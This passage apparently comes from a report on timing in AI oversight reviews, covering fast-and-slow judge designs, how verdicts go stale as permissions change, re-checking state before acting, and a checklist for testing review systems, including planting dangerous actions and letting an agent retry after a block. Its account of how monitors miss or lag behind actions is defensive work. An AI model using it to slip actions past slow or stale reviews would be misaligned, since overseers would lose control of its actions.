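The combined design from Real-Time Reasoning Gym did much worse than this model when the researchers built the design from a model trained on paused games. Running a fast and a slow model together may therefore not be enough if neither has learned to work under time pressure. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) showed on video, games and system monitoring that some models can, without special training, take in new information as they reason.

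None of the agents in these three game studies oversees anything. A wrong move in a game loses points and the next game starts afresh, whereas an overseer's mistake may be permanent. Still, an operator could try the combined design in a review, with a fast judge reading the slow review's unfinished findings and giving a verdict at the deadline. It is not yet known whether that verdict would be reliable.

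### Verdicts that go out of date

A review can also finish on time and still be wrong because the situation has changed since it began. Pan and colleagues measure the age of an action from when the agent observes the game to when its move takes effect. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the agent looked. The response took 824 milliseconds, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, so it turned one square too late and died.

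The age of a verdict likewise runs from the moment the reviewer reads the evidence until the action takes effect. If relevant changes occur at random, once every c seconds on average, the chance that a verdict of age a still applies is

e^(−a/c).

Suppose someone changes a server's permissions every ten minutes on average. A 70-second review has an 89% chance of still applying when it finishes. If the same review runs on one machine, it takes 1,060 seconds and the chance is only 17%.

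The system should therefore record which version of the files and permissions the reviewer examined, and compare it with the current version just before acting. Cordon does this for its private copy, and it ties each approval to one action, one destination and one time period. If something relevant has changed, the reviewer has to repeat the affected parts of the review.

Repeating the whole review may not work. On one machine, it would take about six attempts on average, or 103 minutes, before one finished without a change to the permissions. The operator could instead block these changes during the review, if the people who need them can wait, or split the review so that the parts most likely to change come last.

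### A checklist for testing under a running clock

An operator can test a review system on past cases before relying on it. The test should count the time the review takes, since time will also pass during a real decision.

1. Start timing when the evidence becomes available, and stop when the action takes effect. Include queues, preparation and any wait for a person.
2. Run each case twice, once with the situation frozen during the review and once with it changing. The difference between the results is the cost of the delay.
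3. When a verdict is late, carry out the real fallback in the test system and score what happens. Repeat this with many late verdicts at once.
4. Report delays separately for cleared cases and for those that go to the slow check. Set limits for the slowest cases as well as the average. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), for example, aims for 90% of checks to finish within 100 milliseconds, and achieved about 60 milliseconds at loads from 5 to 50 requests a second.
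5. Double the share of doubtful cases and see whether the second stage keeps up.
6. Plant dangerous actions, and count how many the fast check misses and how many the whole system misses. Let the agent retry after a block.
7. Change a relevant fact halfway through a review. The system should notice before it acts on the verdict.
8. Undo an action after someone else has made further changes. Check that the mistake is gone and that the later work is still there.
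9. Run the test with no person available to answer questions.
10. Speed up the clock until the system fails. Pan and colleagues ran their games at one and a half times and twice the normal speed. If a review works at normal speed but fails when events move 10% faster, its deadline leaves too little margin.
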